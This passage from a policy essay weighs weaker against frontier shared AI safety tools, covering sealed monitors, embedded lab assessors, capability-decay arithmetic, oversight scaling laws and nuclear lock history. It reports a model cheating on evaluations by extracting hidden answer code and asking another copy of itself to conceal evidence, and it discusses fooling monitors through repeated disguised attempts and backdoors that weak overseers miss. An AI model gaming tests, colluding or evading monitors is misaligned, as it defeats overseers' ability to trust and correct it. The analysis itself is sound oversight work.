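Members could avoid much of this by acting on failures but giving passes little weight. A failure is reliable because the old test has brought out a real dangerous ability. Members could also set an expiry date for every pass and regularly compare the old test with newer methods on the same model to see how much it now misses. These measures would cost far less than a frontier tool, but they depend on officials taking the warnings seriously when a developer is pressing them to approve a profitable model.

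The members could instead update the test with the newest elicitation techniques, but these are among the things a leading developer is least willing to share.

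## The case for limiting disclosure and access instead of capability

A developer that won't give rivals its best elicitation techniques might still agree to use them in a shared test if the rivals see only the result. Cases like this motivate the third position, which is that if parties avoid a shared tool mainly because of what it would reveal and who would control it, they should negotiate over disclosure and control and make the tool as capable as possible.

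Limiting disclosure and access is mainly meant to prevent leaks of secrets, which weakening a tool does little to stop. A monitor that can only report "breach" or "no breach" reveals very little of what it reads. These limits must also keep rivals from copying the frontier model inside the tool, a risk that a weaker tool avoids because it doesn't contain one.

### Publish the method, hide the questions

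The parties to a shared evaluation can publish what the test measures, how they score it and which scores trigger which safeguards, but keep the questions secret. This prevents developers from training their models on the questions and avoids spreading hazardous knowledge about biology or hacking.

Somebody still has to bring the questions and the model together. The test's owner could copy a model it receives, and the developer could train on any questions it receives. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a way to avoid both risks, in which each owner encrypts its part so that only a protected computing environment can unlock it. The environment decrypts both parts, runs the test and releases the results. A third party that both sides trust could instead run the test on its own computers.

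Rivals would also want to know that the hidden questions are fair. Each side could write half of them. The operator could publish each batch after replacing it, so anyone could compare the old questions with the published method.

### Seal a strong tool and limit its answers

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to any question that a model can answer about secret data. In a classic cryptography puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other how much they have. A friend they both trusted could compare the amounts for them, and the paper proposes using an AI model in place of the friend.

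The millionaires agree on a model, the exact prompt, the form of the inputs (two whole numbers) and the permitted outputs ("first" or "second"). Each then submits a figure, the model answers, and the environment erases everything. Cryptographers can already solve this puzzle without AI, and with stronger guarantees. A model is useful when the question involves messy data, such as computer code or activity logs, and nobody can turn it into a precise calculation.

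In another of their examples, a regulator wants to check that a company stores its customers' data safely, and the company wants to protect its business secrets. They agree on a model and a prompt. The model reads the company's code and database but can answer only "yes" or "no", and both sides hear about it if the answer is "yes".

The environment must keep no memory of the data, and the users must be able to verify how information enters and leaves it. The model must also be honest and good enough at the task, so this design favours strong models. Shumailov and colleagues tested how well a model could do such work by having Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, check colourings of 1,000 small networks, where a colouring was correct if no two connected points had the same colour. The model recognised only 14 percent of the correct ones. Today's models are far more capable, but a weak model is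 still a particular problem here because users who see only "yes" or "no" can't spot a mistake in its reasoning.

Two rival states could use this design for the monitor in their data centres. The leading state would supply a frontier model, secure hardware would keep the other state from copying it, and the monitor would show both governments only one of two words. Arms-control researchers have designed information barriers for much the same purpose, which show inspectors only an agreed verdict about a secret warhead.

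Users check which program secure hardware ran by comparing it with one they know. Shumailov and colleagues say that this effectively restricts the design to models whose weights are known. The two states would then again be limited to an open-weight monitor that is less capable than the best AI systems. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could inspect a secret one inside the environment and report any problems, but they call this only a "soft guarantee". A weaker public model might miss a backdoor in a stronger secret one.

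The hardware available at the time also had security gaps. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips did not keep data in their memory confidential, so operators would have had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on to clear the memory. An outsider might also learn something from how long a computation takes or how much power it uses. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a newer design that also runs generative models inside secure hardware, with extra protection for sensitive inputs and a more efficient way for several parties to verify the result.

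### Set tiers and schedule upgrades

To set up tiered access, the parties rank a tool's functions by how much harm each could do in the wrong hands. They decide what a user must do to qualify for each tier, then appoint someone to vet applicants, log their use and demote those who break the rules. For a tool that finds software flaws, the lowest tier might let users scan only software they own, while the highest might also let them generate working exploits to confirm that a flaw is real.

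A scheduled right to upgrade is meant to keep a shared tool from going out of date. A state may refuse to install whatever its rival builds next, but accept today's version together with a procedure for replacing it. For example, the members could agree that any member may propose a new version once the tool is more than four months behind on a stated measure. The others would have 60 days to examine it, and it would take effect unless one of them found a specific defect. If every upgrade needed unanimous approval, a member that benefited from an outdated tool could block its replacement by doing nothing. The Open Skies Treaty also had a procedure for approving new sensors.

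### A joint Chinese and Western paper

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could check each other's AI commitments. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that works on international AI safety, published it on 24 November. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers.

One paper looks at how governments can turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. "We develop AI responsibly" is too vague, but an inspector could check that no training run in a certain building exceeded a stated amount of computing. The paper describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches to checking claims and treats them as complementary. A government could therefore combine human inspectors with secure hardware that proves which program it ran.

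Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification methods through research that both trust. This matters for a sealed tool because whoever builds the seal may know how to break it. Shih and colleagues don't present any mechanism as ready for use, though some are more mature than others. Finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing, and talks with officials and companies.

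### Assessors inside the leading companies

Embedded assessors are the closest working example of deep access with limited disclosure, though they are people rather than a sealed tool. These outside experts work inside an AI company, study its private models and records, and publish their conclusions, while the company keeps much of the evidence secret.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are competitors, but all four accepted a common examiner in a pilot run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem). With a few stated exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

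This is good evidence for the third position, because four competitors joined and none kept the examiner away from its best models. But all four are American, and letting an outsider examine your model is less risky than installing a rival's model in your data centre.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of its safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore shows that information to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*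 (2026) points out that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions.

Anthropic heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

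On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's conditions. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined.

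Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the review. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

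Many safety researchers think these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

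Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details, and Transluce has no enforceable right to that access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

### Someone has to be trusted

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established standard for who should run a sealed model. They suggest a neutral host that all participants trust. American companies can choose METR, but China is unlikely to regard an American non-profit as neutral, and there is no obvious alternative.

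A trusted host also attracts attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that gave them paid use of public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group got sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses. A host that held the best models of two rival states would face much stronger attackers.

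Even a host that is honest and secure can be wrong. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. METR's work at Anthropic supports her concern. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a one-word verdict would have hidden that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

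Output limits therefore work best for narrow questions that a reliable method can answer, such as whether the number of chips in a building matches what its owner declared. They work badly for a question like "Is this model safe?" If the parties must ask it anyway, the assessor should at least be free to explain how much evidence is missing and whether that evidence could change the conclusion.

### Yes-or-no answers add up

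A tool that answers only yes or no can still reveal almost all of a secret if it answers enough questions. Suppose a state knows that its rival's largest training run used between 0 and 1,000 units of computing, and a sealed tool will tell it whether the run exceeded any number it names. The state asks about 500 first, then about 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. Ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, so the state can learn the figure to within one unit without breaking the seal.

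A tool that erases its memory after every answer can't detect this, because only the questioner remembers the earlier answers. The parties can prevent it by writing a single question with a fixed threshold into their agreement. They can also limit how often anyone may ask and let every member see each request.

A limit on requests would also make a sealed monitor harder to fool. A state with its own copy of an open-weight monitor can try millions of disguises for a forbidden action until one gets through. If it has to submit each attempt to a sealed model that allows 100 requests a month and logs them all, it will learn much more slowly, and the logs may expose what it is doing. The limit loses this advantage if anyone can download the same model that is sealed.

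### Lower tiers get weaker tools

Tiered access can offend parties outside the top tier. The chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's published report on the company. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the redacted information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Six employees of an American non-profit can therefore see evidence withheld from legislators in a close American ally. Countries with worse relations with the United States would expect even less access, and Pakistan has already warned against safety measures that deny countries technology.

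Clear entry conditions that any country could meet would reduce the resentment. The members could also promise that everyone will receive today's top version after a fixed delay, perhaps six months. But until then, countries in the lower tiers would be using a tool that others had deliberately kept less capable than the best AI systems.

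## How much a tool loses by being behind, and when wide use makes up for it

Countries in the lower tier have to work out how much they lose by using a weaker tool, as do rivals who agree to keep a shared tool behind the frontier. The case for weaker tools is strongest if a tool loses usefulness slowly as it falls further behind the frontier, and if one unprotected party can make everyone else unsafe. The case for frontier tools is strongest if even a short lag makes a tool useless, or if one excellent tool can protect everybody.

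### A formula for the gap

Several measures of AI capability have grown exponentially, doubling in a roughly fixed time. If a measure doubles every d months, a tool that is L months behind the frontier has 2^(−L/d) of the frontier's current value. With a lag of eight months and a doubling time of four, the tool is two doublings behind and has a quarter of the frontier's value.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. METR times human experts on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that predicts how often an AI model will complete a task of a given length. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is one half. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled newcomer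 to the project two hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which gives the earlier trend as a doubling every four months. That is close to 131 days, so 131 days is a reasonable central value.

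The table applies the formula to the two open-weight models whose lags Raschka estimated in December, and to a year-old frontier model.

| Basis of the shared tool | Days behind | Share kept if d is 196 days | Share kept if d is 131 days | Share kept if d is 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| Amazon Ergo | 177 | 53% | 39% | 25% |
| Year-old frontier model | 365 | 28% | 14% | 6% |

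Raschka measured these lags on a combined index, not on task length, so the percentages are only rough, but they still show how much the choice of model could matter. At the central rate, a government that insists on an American open-weight model instead of a Chinese one would cut its tool's share from about three-fifths to two-fifths.

A tool keeps the same share of the frontier's value if it always stays the same number of days behind, but it loses half its share every d days if nobody updates it. Suppose a consortium starts with a model 93 days behind the frontier and replaces it every 120 days with another that is 93 days behind. At the central rate, the tool's share falls from 61 percent just after each replacement to 32 percent just before the next. To keep at least 80 percent of the frontier's time horizon, the consortium would have to keep the lag at or below 42 days at all times.

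### What a shorter time horizon costs in practice

A tool with a quarter of the frontier's time horizon can be nearly as useful on short tasks but much less useful on long ones. Suppose a frontier model has a horizon of 16 hours, a shared tool has a horizon of 4 hours, and each model's odds of success halve whenever a task takes an expert twice as long. On a check that would take an expert ten minutes, the frontier model would succeed 99 percent of the time and the shared tool 96 percent. On an eight-hour investigation, the figures would be 67 and 33 percent.

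The loss is therefore small on short checks and large on long ones. But even on short checks, the weaker tool makes four times as many mistakes. That may be acceptable if people review a few hundred results a week, but probably not if the tool checks millions of actions a day by itself.

Some differences in time horizon are also less important than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a steady relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for AI. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes, so the formula should be a better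 guide for tools that can already handle tasks lasting hours.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

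A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how hard it can be to measure one model. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got a horizon of about 11.3 hours if it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 20 months of progress at the central rate.

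This would cause trouble for an agreement that lets members upgrade a tool once it is more than four months behind on a stated measure. A member that opposed an upgrade could pick the scoring rule that made the gap look small. Members would need to agree in advance on how to score cheating and what to do when the newest models are too good for the test. METR already considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its earlier set of tasks.

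Capability may also grow more slowly in real work than on such tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If the doubling time in real safety work is longer than 131 days, a tool loses less by being a few months behind.

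How much a tool loses by being behind also depends on the kind of work it does. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that this may not hold for tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR's November update included some tasks of that kind. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. A shared tool for such work might lose little by being six months old, but only because the newest models can't do it well either.

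### When an ability arrives suddenly

The formula assumes steady growth, but some abilities don't grow steadily. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small interactive games that models have never seen and whose rules they must work out by playing. Humans can solve them, but frontier models scored under 1 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026. ddxgz reports in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent.

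The news site The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent on the standard test setup by the summer. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3 percent on the same setup, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

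A tool that stayed on GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI moved to GPT-6 Astra would have dropped to an eighth of the newer model's score within a few months. The formula predicts about 61 percent for a three-month lag. A monitor that falls behind in this way might work well until a new generation of agents appears, then fail to follow what they are doing.

Part of such a loss may be avoidable without a newer model. The standard setup for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark discards GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score tripled when the company let it keep its reasoning between steps and summarise old material instead of cutting it off. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent with a setup that made similar changes. Members of a consortium could improve the software around a shared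 model in this way without changing the model itself, which might be easier to agree on than a new model from a rival.

### Weaker models that oversee stronger ones

Bengio wants a guardrail to be about as smart as the agent it checks. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how much worse oversight gets when the overseer is less capable. They treat oversight as a game between a weaker model and the stronger model it supervises, and use four games: a debate, a war game, a search for backdoors in computer code, and the party game Mafia, in which some players secretly work against the rest.

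They express each model's skill as an Elo rating, a system from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 100 points below an opponent can expect to score 36 percent of the points, one 200 points below 24 percent, and one 400 points below 9 percent.

Engels and colleagues then used the results to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated success rates of 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for backdoors in code and 9.4 percent for the war game. The rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger.

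The large difference between debate and the other games suggests that the design of the task can matter as much as the overseer's ability. A judge in a debate has to compare arguments, which is probably easier than finding a backdoor that a stronger model has hidden. Two states that could not agree on a stronger monitor might therefore do better with a different procedure. For example, one strong model could criticise another's work in front of a weaker judge, though an overseer that succeeds half the time is still far from safe.

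Engels and colleagues also found that skill at a particular oversight game rises with general ability only within a certain range. Below that range, a model is incompetent at the game, and more intelligence makes no difference. Above it, the model already does about as well as possible, so more intelligence adds nothing. Within the range, any loss of general ability weakens the overseer.

A tool whose task is easy for last year's models loses nothing by using one. If even the best models are incompetent at the task, an older model is no worse. Being months behind matters for tasks between these extremes. A tool can move from one case to another as the systems it oversees improve and its task becomes harder. These differences largely explain why people can disagree so sharply about weaker tools and all have good examples.

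Engels and colleagues measured differences in skill, so none of this converts a lag in months into a chance of failure. Their games also didn't involve a monitor inside a real company. METR's June evaluation provides some evidence from practice. OpenAI's internal monitoring caught several kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly and that the company noticed. It added that if future models misbehave much less, one possible explanation will be that they have learned to evade detection.

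The members of a consortium would face that ambiguity whenever their ageing monitor raised fewer alarms. They could resolve part of it by planting known kinds of violations in the logs and counting how many the monitor catches. This measures directly what the formula can only indicate, but it can't show how the monitor handles tricks the testers haven't thought of.

### Tools that need very little intelligence

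A tool that counts computing power hardly needs AI. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them for 30 days at 40 percent of full speed. Thirty days are about 2.6 million seconds, so the centre has performed roughly 10²⁵ operations. A ten-year-old computer gets the same answer as a new one. The input can be wrong if the owner hides some chips or tampers with the meter, but a better calculator wouldn't correct it.

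A meter can still count training operations correctly after the count has become a worse guide to a model's capability. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with half the computing, a fixed limit on operations allows a more dangerous model than it was meant to. The members then have to change the limit in the agreement, but they can keep the same meter.

Activity logs are similar. The equipment only has to record everything an agent does and prevent anyone from altering the record. If a weak monitor overlooks something today, a stronger one can read the same log next year. A check that late can't stop an agent from copying itself out of a data centre, but it may still help states deter each other from cheating.

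Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, separate safety work that can be done without advancing capability, including documentation standards, incident response procedures, access controls, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content. They classify other work as closely tied to capability, such as technical alignment research and methods for overseeing more advanced systems. Evaluation appears in both groups. Writing a test protocol needs little advanced AI, but some evaluations require sophisticated reasoning by the AI that carries them out.

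Their division is based on whether sharing the work would help others build stronger AI. It is also a fairly good guide to how much a tool loses by being behind, because work that needs advanced AI both reveals more and goes out of date faster. Tools that detect harmful content are an exception. They may be easy to share, but people keep finding new ways to disguise such content, so an old version will miss more and more of it. For a meter or a log, there is little reason to argue over weaker tools, because rivals can share it without giving away a lead and an old version works just as well.

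### How the protection of many parties adds up

Economists usually assumed that when many people contribute to a shared benefit, the total benefit is the sum of their contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two exceptions. If person i contributes xᵢ, the shared amount X of a weakest-link good is the minimum of all the xᵢ, so everyone gets the level that the smallest contributor provides. For a best-shot good, X is the maximum, so only the largest contribution counts.

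If each family on an island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the island floods at the lowest stretch, and raising the others doesn't help. A cure for a disease is a best-shot good, because only one laboratory needs to succeed, provided it shares the result.

Blomquist and colleagues apply both ideas to AI safety. They compare basic monitoring with disease control, which needs surveillance everywhere because an outbreak in one country can spread to the rest. They suggest that breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified, could be best-shot goods. A third group, which includes common assessment standards, depends on the combined effort of many parties. If some countries stay out, developers may move to places with looser rules.

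A monitor that stops AI agents from escaping is close to a weakest-link good if a single escape could harm everyone. An excellent monitor at one company does not help much if agents can escape from four others. A new method for detecting deception is closer to a best-shot good, because one research group can discover it and all developers can then use it. Many tools have elements of both kinds of good. Once one person finds a flaw in a widely used program, for example, every user still has to install the fix.

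The two kinds of good also create different incentives. People do well to wait for somebody else to provide a best-shot good, but anyone who contributes less than the others to a weakest-link good reduces their own benefit too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, therefore expected free riding (living off other people's contributions) to be lowest with weakest-link goods and highest with best-shot goods. Their experiments, in which participants moved one after another, strongly confirmed this.

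That is encouraging for a shared monitor, because each member has a selfish reason to keep its own copy working as long as the others do. A leading developer also has a reason to help the least protected one, even if it is a competitor. But this holds only if every party wants the shared benefit more than the advantages of breaking the rules. A state might break them if it thinks it can win a race by switching off its monitor, an incentive that a family maintaining its sea wall doesn't have.

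For best-shot goods, the party with the most to gain may pay for everything. Blomquist and colleagues note that a great power can have enough resources and interest to provide such a good alone. Wide participation in building the tool is then unnecessary, and it makes sense to let the strongest developer build the best version it can, though the others still need access to it.

### Five developers and two tools

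An invented example shows how much the choice between these goals matters. Five developers each run AI systems that could cause a serious accident within the next year. Without a shared safety tool, each has a 0.2 chance of getting through the year safely. Only two developers will accept the stronger of the two available tools, which raises each one's chance to 0.9. All five will accept the weaker tool, which raises each one's chance to 0.6. Assume for now that one developer's success or failure doesn't affect another's.

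With the strong tool, the chance that all five are safe is 0.9² × 0.2³, or about 0.006. With the weaker tool it is 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, 12 times as high. If one accident anywhere would be a disaster for everyone, the weaker tool is clearly better.

The strong tool is slightly better, however, if a single safe developer is enough, for instance because that developer could help the others recover. The chance that at least one developer is safe equals one minus the chance that all five fail. This is 1 − 0.1² × 0.8³, or about 0.995, with the strong tool and 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.990, with the weaker tool. The difference is small because both tools make it very unlikely that all five fail.

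Neither tool does well by the stricter standard, that no developer has an accident. Even if every developer uses the weaker tool, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one has an accident. To give five developers an even chance of all being safe, a tool would have to raise each one's probability of safety to 0.87, nearly the level the strong tool achieves for two developers. When one failure is enough for disaster, the tool has to be both good and widely used.

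The result in this example depends heavily on how many developers adopt the weaker tool. If only the original two do, the chance that all five are safe falls to 0.003, less than half the chance with the strong tool. If a third developer joins, the chance rises to 0.009, which is higher than with the strong tool. One additional developer can therefore justify the loss of strength, but only if that developer would have refused the strong tool.

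The better choice of tool also depends on who the members are. Suppose the two developers that accept the strong tool are the leaders, and that an accident at either would do ten times as much harm as one at a smaller developer. If a smaller developer's accident counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 4.4 units with the strong tool and 9.2 with the weaker one. The two tools are equally good when a leader's accident is twice as harmful as a smaller developer's. Above that, strong protection for the leaders alone reduces expected harm more than moderate protection for everyone, at least if the harms simply add up.

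Different developers could use different tools. If the two leaders used the strong tool and the other three used the weaker one, the chance that all five are safe would be 0.9² × 0.6³, or about 0.175. That is more than twice the chance if all five used the weaker tool. This supports tiered access, and also letting leading companies add a shared monitor to their own stronger ones. The argument fails if the three smaller developers refuse to join unless they get the same tool as the leaders.

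### How long the weaker tool stays ahead

So far the weaker tool's protection has been constant. Now suppose its makers never update it, while the owners of the strong tool keep theirs at the frontier. A useless tool would leave a developer with the same 0.2 chance of being safe as having no tool, so only the extra 0.4 from the weaker tool can decay. Suppose this extra protection halves every 131 days, the central estimate of the doubling time for task length. After t days, each developer with the weaker tool has a 0.2 + 0.4 × 2^(−t/131) chance of being safe.

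| Days without an update | Chance that each developer is safe | Chance that all five are safe | Average number of safe developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.078 | 3.0 |
| 67 | 0.48 | 0.025 | 2.4 |
| 131 | 0.40 | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| 167 | 0.37 | 0.0065 | 1.8 |
| 262 | 0.30 | 0.0024 | 1.5 |

With the strong tool, the chance that all five developers are safe stays at 0.0065 and the average number of safe developers stays at 2.4. The weaker tool loses its advantage on the average after 67 days, and on the chance that all five are safe after 167 days. The second advantage lasts longer because the three developers without the strong tool are so likely to fail.

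If the protection halves every 89 days instead, the weaker tool falls behind after 46 days by the average and 114 days by the strict standard. Updating every four months, which is often enough at the slower rate, would then be slightly too late. Each update that returned the tool to its original lag would also restore its protection. A consortium that wants to trail the frontier should therefore arrange a dependable way to update its tool before it decides how far behind to stay.

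The protection a tool actually provides need not fall at the same rate as its relative task length. A meter that counts operations would lose hardly any of its value, while a monitor could lose most of its value in a week if a new generation of agents learned to hide from it. The dates when the ranking flips are therefore much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look.

### Failures that happen together

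The assumption that the developers succeed or fail independently is doubtful, because all five run the same weaker tool. If an agent finds a way past one copy, the same trick will probably work on the others. In the extreme case, the tool has a 0.6 probability of working for everyone and a 0.4 probability of failing for everyone.

The chance that all five developers are safe then rises from 0.078 to 0.6, because there are no longer five separate chances for an accident. But the chance that at least one is safe falls from 0.990 to 0.6. With the strong tool, these chances are 0.007 and 0.949 if the tool also works or fails for both of its users together and the three developers without a tool remain independent. The gap between the tools in the chance that at least one developer is safe therefore grows from half a percentage point to 35 points.

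Assuming that failures are independent therefore makes a shared tool look worse than it is at preventing even one accident, and much better than it is at preventing a complete failure. A real tool's failures would be only partly independent, because some accidents would come from local mistakes, such as a monitor one company installed wrongly, and others from weaknesses in every copy.

The calculation also leaves out that a widely used tool is a more attractive target. People and AI agents will put more effort into defeating it, so its 0.6 may drop as more members join. An accident at one developer could also spread to the others, for example if an escaped agent attacked their computers. That would reduce the value of having one well-protected developer among several unprotected ones.

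The members could reduce the risk of all failing together by each adding a different check. Suppose the shared tool again works for everyone or for no one, and that when it fails, each developer's own check independently keeps that developer safe half the time. The chance that at least one developer is safe rises from 0.6 to nearly 0.99. The chance that all five are safe rises only from 0.6 to 0.61, because all five checks would have to succeed when the tool fails.

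## Sharing nuclear weapon locks with rivals

The case for weaker shared tools depends on rivals being willing to share and accept a simple tool when they would refuse an advanced one. Nuclear history offers a rare test of this. In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic design of a lock for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Decades later, it withheld more complex safety technology from China and Pakistan but shared some with Russia.

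In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses interviews and archives to explain the difference. He argues that states that distrust each other can share simple technology, but that sharing complex technology requires scientists who have already worked together.

### What the lock does

A permissive action link, or PAL, keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. In a 1961 design, a small receiver inside the weapon interrupted the arming circuits until it got the correct signal. A cable connected the receiver to a socket the crew could reach.

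The United States first wanted these locks to guard against its own allies and soldiers. American inspectors in Germany and Turkey had found aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons, with foreign pilots in the cockpits and one young American sentry with a carbine to stop them from taking off. According to the National Security Archive, officials worried about "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". In *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

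Some early locks were mechanical combination locks with three digits, and others were electrical switches with four-digit codes. A thief who could try one code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. Engineers also realised that a skilled person could wire around the lock. A basic PAL therefore gave guards time to recover a stolen weapon, but could not protect it indefinitely.

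Later designers buried the lock deep inside the weapon and added a protective skin. If anyone tried to get past it, the weapon disabled itself and had to go back to the factory. The most advanced type listed by the Nuclear Weapon Archive has a 12-digit code. Trying every code at ten seconds each would take more than 300,000 years, and the later types also lock up after a limited number of wrong attempts.

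An engineer can explain the basic lock without discussing any warhead. The later lock is part of the weapon, so explaining it fully might reveal how the weapon is built.

### Why complexity gets in the way

Earlier scholars mostly explained a state's refusal to share safety technology by its motives. Helping a rival with nuclear safety might look like approval of its weapons, and could be unpopular at home. Ding accepts that these concerns matter, but argues that a state may want to help and still find it too hard to do so safely.

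One difficulty is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. A competent engineer could build a basic lock from a short description, but fitting a complex one into an unfamiliar warhead takes judgement about what might fail and how to test it, which people usually learn from someone who has done it. The two sides' specialists therefore have to talk at length, and may reveal secrets by accident.

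Both sides also have reason to fear the exchange. The sharing state may expose weaknesses in the locks on its own weapons. The receiving state may have to describe its warheads to get useful advice, and it cannot easily rule out that a foreign device has a backdoor for disabling them. Scientists who have worked together for years are better at telling innocent questions from attempts to learn secrets, and at helping without revealing any.

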